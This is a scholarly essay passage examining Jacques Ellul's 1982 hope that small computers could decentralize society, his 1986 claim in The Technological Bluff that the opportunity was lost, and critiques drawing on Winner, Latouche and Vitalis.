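Some readers took *Changer de révolution* as a sign that Ellul had come to accept technique. In *Le Prochain Monde* ("The Next World", 1985), Albert Bressand and Catherine Distler cited him as an example of technology's strongest opponents reconsidering it. According to Ellul, they thought he had changed his view because some new techniques helped decentralization and gave people more free time. He answered them in the foreword to *The Technological Bluff*, dated October 8, 1986. In the same passage, he said that the opportunity he had described in 1982 was gone.

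### Ellul's reply to Bressand and Distler

Ellul denied that he had ever opposed technique, because he considered opposing it as absurd as opposing an avalanche. He also pointed out that he had called technique ambivalent as early as 1950. He complained mainly that Bressand and Distler had ignored half of his argument. He wrote that he had never denied that some techniques could decentralize, but that he expected this to change society only if an anti-state socialism came to power and the economy changed at the same time. He therefore denied "reexamining any of my previous analyses".

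Later in the book, Ellul distinguishes his position from the more common expectation that technique will decentralize society on its own, which is a bet that machines will produce a new social order. Ellul had bet that a socialism of liberty would use small machines to bring technique under political control, and he calls the two bets "obviously antithetical". For example, a minister who sends a computer to every town hall and waits for local democracy to follow is making the bet Ellul rejects. A town that wins control of its own budget and then buys a computer to manage it is closer to what he had in mind.

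His earlier work gives him some support. In 1977 he wrote that the computer would not decentralize "by itself", which leaves open what it might do in a different society. In the same book, in a passage on the Czech philosopher Radovan Richta, he set out the idea that modern technology leads to decentralization "if allowed to act". He therefore already knew the argument when micro-computers gave him a reason to use it.

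The wish to use machines to free people's time is older still. Chastenet told Ranc (2020) that the "Directives" of 1935 already proposed that machines take over repetitive work, with safeguards to keep the gains out of capitalists' hands. By 1982 Ellul had held this position for almost fifty years, and he thought he had found better machines for the purpose.

The 1969 book is also compatible with his reply, although he does not appeal to it. In it he called for a revolution "against the predictable course of history", which suggests he thought people could change a predictable course. If his determinism is read as conditional, meaning that technique fixes the future unless people break with it, the 1982 argument describes one way to make the break.

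### Where the reply is weaker

Ellul was nevertheless more hostile to this hope in 1977, when he dismissed the decentralizing computer as a utopia, than he admitted in 1986. Bressand and Distler may have missed his conditions, but they had good reason to notice a change of tone.

Ellul overstated his consistency in another way. In the foreword he says that events have confirmed everything he wrote in his first book on technique, and that he has no need to "correct or modify anything". A few pages later he admits he was wrong to forecast in 1977 that computer power would level off. He could answer that the mistake was in the later book, and that continued growth agreed with a law he had formulated in 1950, by which techniques advance in geometric progression. But he also writes that his analyses of 1977 are still valid. The mistake matters because the progress he failed to expect also produced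 cheap micro-computers. Most likely, these machines changed his mind about what was practicable, even if they did not change his general theory.

Ellul's idea of revolution changed more than his theory of technique did. In 1969 he asked for lower efficiency and refused to offer a program, but his 1982 program depended on the efficiency of a new technique. A defender could reply that a society may use efficient machines for dull work and still be less efficient as a whole, which is roughly what Dandieu had proposed. That would reconcile the machines with the four losses of 1969, but it would not explain why Ellul now considered a program useful.

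The most serious conflict concerns ambivalence, the point on which he corrected Bressand and Distler. If good intentions cannot separate the good effects of a technique from the bad, revolutionaries cannot do what he wanted in 1982 and use modern techniques only to liberate people. In the furniture workshop, a computer that stores the settings of the cutting machine can also record how many minutes each person spends on a chair leg. If the twelve owners agree to ignore the record, they are relying on good use of the computer, an answer Ellul usually dismissed.

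He could have said that a technique has a different mixture of effects in a different society, and that the bad ones would remain but do less harm. The owners would still have the record of everyone's minutes, but no manager could dismiss anyone because of it. This would make his two positions consistent, but he would have to concede a good deal to Coriat and other Marxists, who had always said that a machine's effects depend on who controls it.

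Whether the 1982 argument also conflicts with the autonomy of technique depends on how strictly one reads "autonomy". Jerónimo, Garcia and Mitcham, in *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century*, compare this autonomy to the position of the medieval Church, which dominated many other institutions. Dominance of this kind can end, so a revolution against it is at least conceivable. But Jerónimo and colleagues also explain that, in Ellul's account, neither political nor economic priorities govern technical change. If so, it is hard to see how a new government could redirect it within a few years.

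### Small computers in *The Technological Bluff*

Much of what Ellul writes in the body of the book is more sweeping than the claim that, by 1986, it was too late for small computers to help decentralize society. He writes that the computer "does not change the technical system; it simply confirms it". He compares the great inventions of the period to a car's speed. Just as a driver who goes faster is still driving a car, a society with computers is still a technical society.

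Ellul knew that industry had progressed through larger plants and greater energy consumption, while computing progressed by making things smaller and used little energy. But he now considered it an illusion that the "micro" involved anything except a search for power. He also argued that computers might lead to local initiatives but "cannot avoid interconnections that inevitably mean centralization". This implies that the furniture makers' links with the sawmills of their district would not stay local, and that they would end up working in a network whose rules they had not made.

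These reasons would have applied in 1982 too. If connecting computers inevitably centralizes a society, Ellul's hope was mistaken from the start, though he does not draw this conclusion. In his chapter on human mastery over technique, he writes that people who face its power take refuge in wishes and "hopeful programs, as I showed in Changer de révolution". He may be including his own program, or he may mean that the book had described other people's. He then quotes the philosopher André Gorz, who wanted tools that a commune could control, and mentions Ivan Illich's similar ideas. Ellul had proposed something close to this himself, so it is more likely that he is including his own program.

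Ellul kept some of the hope. Near the start of the book, he says he could almost accept the enthusiasm for computers when he considers that "the microchip might work in favor of freedom". He also returns to a question he had left open in 1977, whether computers could give the technical system real feedback about the harm it does. The sentence on interconnection is his firmest statement about small computers, but some of his other statements do not fit it.

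### How could the opportunity close so quickly?

According to the foreword, Ellul had warned that the time for change was short, "perhaps only months, at most only a few years". By October 1986 he thought those years had passed and that people had "lost a decisive opportunity in human history". He does not name an event that ended the opportunity, but the rest of the book suggests some explanations.

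Ellul argues that organizations cannot simply add a computer to what they already do. When railways arrived, a traveler could still go by horse, but a business that buys a computer has to adapt its offices, staff, production and distribution to it. This helps explain why the opportunity would be short. For example, three workshops with computers could agree in an afternoon on how to keep their records. Once the bank, the tax office and two hundred other firms have built their procedures around a different system, the workshops can hardly refuse it. Ellul does not use this argument to explain his deadline, but it fits his statement that techniques bring irreversible effects.

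France had also begun to distribute the new equipment on a large scale. In 1982, the year of *Changer de révolution*, the telecommunications official Gérard Théry said that the time for debating Teletel was over. Teletel was a national information service that people used through a small terminal called the Minitel. Ellul reports that France had 800,000 of these terminals and more than a thousand services by 1985. The supposedly convivial messaging service Thélème charged 230 francs an hour, or about 6,900 francs a month for someone who used it an hour a day. Small machines were entering homes through a national plan, at prices more suitable for businesses than for neighbors.

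Ellul considered a change in public attitudes even more important. He thought that since the early 1980s people had stopped openly resisting technique. Entertainment, advertising and convenient devices had made it seem ordinary, so people no longer faced a demand to adapt to the machine, and opponents could not say exactly what they opposed. He called this outflanking of resistance the "great innovation" of the period. If he was right, the public whose support he needed was losing interest in revolution just as he proposed one.

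None of this shows that the opportunity had closed by 1986. Ellul estimated that 90 percent of people remained outside the new network services except to get a little information, so most of the population had not yet adapted to them. The deadline is also hard to reconcile with his remarks on the United States. In the foreword he says that Americans took *The Technological Society* seriously when it was already too late for them to do anything. The translation appeared there in 1964. In 1969 he had insisted that revolutionaries attack the technological society where it was most advanced. If the most advanced country was already lost, a French revolution in 1982 could not have met that requirement. He may have believed that small computers reopened the possibility of revolution everywhere, but he does not say so.

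### Who was to act in time?

The deadline was especially short for the revolution Ellul had in mind, because the personal awareness he had demanded of every revolutionary in 1969 takes time to acquire. In *The Technological Bluff* he cites an English sociologist's finding that people need five years to lose the reflexes they acquire from television. That alone would take longer than his deadline allowed, leaving no time to take on the state.

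Trade unions were the obvious candidates to move faster, since they already had members, money and experience of conflict. Ellul says they might have hoped to become the main instrument for mastering technique. But automation was dividing their members. Drawing on the historian Jean Chesneaux, he explains that one automated machine may need six kinds of workers, some to plan or program, others to install, maintain or watch over it. Many work for subcontractors and never meet, so they have little chance to discover what interests they share. He adds that French unions in the 1970s kept the aims and strategy of the 1930s.

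A government could have acted quickly, but the French Socialists were in office, and Ellul had dismissed their 1981 victory within weeks. That left no party, union or movement that he thought could meet his conditions in time. It seems he never identified a political way to realize the technical possibility he saw. He comes close to conceding this when he describes mastery as a nontechnical power greater than technique, and adds in a parenthesis that experience shows every attempt at mastery to be "always too late", which would presumably have applied to an attempt in 1982.

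He knew from experience how hard it was to keep up. He had abandoned a book on computers that, he wrote, "slipped through my fingers as soon as I thought I had grasped it". A scholar who falls two years behind can change his subject, as he did, but a movement that had to reorganize a national economy would be in a much worse position.

Ellul's claim about an opportunity is hard to check because he later declared the opportunity lost. To his credit, he had by his own account announced the time limit in advance, but he did not tell readers how to recognize when it had expired. Two kinds of case could have tested him, but neither occurred. If a country had met both of his conditions in the early 1980s, adopted small computers and remained centralized, his hope would have been wrong. If a country had met the conditions and adopted small computers after 1986, and had then decentralized, he would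 have been wrong that it was too late.

Serge Latouche, an economist in the degrowth movement, which rejects endless economic growth, has objected to this kind of finality. Roy's review essay in The Ellul Forum (2020) quotes him as finding a "world-weary fatalism" in Ellul's view of history. Latouche argues that large technical systems often fail and that their catastrophes give people new chances to question technique, so on his view one missed opportunity need not be the last. But people don't learn from a disaster what to build instead, so his argument is a better reason to expect renewed doubt than to expect decentralization.

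### Whom did small computers strengthen?

In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (1984), the American political theorist Langdon Winner makes a strong case against the political hopes people then had for computers. He uses "mythinformation" for the almost religious belief that widespread computers and easy access to information would automatically produce a better world. His targets are American enthusiasts, and he does not mention Ellul. He notes that people had similar hopes for earlier inventions. In 1924, for example, the writer Joseph K. Hart called electricity a decentralizing form of power because it runs along wires to wherever people need it.

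Winner argues that computers mostly help those who are already powerful. Transnational corporations, government departments, intelligence agencies and armies have the money and staff to exploit each new possibility. A cheap computer lets an ordinary person do more, but large organizations have improved their equipment too, so the balance of power need not change. He says that owning a personal computer no more makes someone a match for the National Security Agency than owning a hang glider makes them a match for the Air Force. As evidence he cites research such as *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger and colleagues, which usually found that powerful groups adapted computerized methods to keep control.

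Winner's argument does not refute Ellul's conditional claim. Winner grants that a computerized society could have decentralized control and social equality if people made concerted efforts to remove the obstacles. He complains that enthusiasts seldom propose such efforts, but Ellul had proposed some. Both men rejected the idea that computers would bring about these changes by themselves.

The hang glider comparison is more damaging to Ellul's hope that people could carry out the change. The furniture workshop can make good chairs in a short day with equipment that is good enough, even if it is less powerful than a large manufacturer, and small computers help with this. But a movement that wants to abolish the army and end wage labor has to overcome the state and large employers, who also have computers. Micro-computing could therefore make a decentralized society easier to run without making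 it easier to bring about.

Thirty years later the French scholar André Vitalis (2015), in *La « révolution numérique »*, used Ellul's thought to assess what had happened. He concludes that digital techniques created new spaces of freedom but also increased control over individual freedoms. For instance, someone can now publish an article without asking an editor, but a company records what every reader looks at. Vitalis also finds that, contrary to several theories, the digital revolution has not provided a solid basis for a liberating political revolution.

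This agrees with what Ellul expected to happen if society did not change. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because anyone who assumes ambivalence will look for gains and losses that come together. It also does not show what small computers would have done under a socialism of liberty. But Vitalis does not share Ellul's 1986 conclusion that it was too late to change course. Almost thirty years later, he still wants people to limit digital development and favor the techniques that promote self-government and knowledge.
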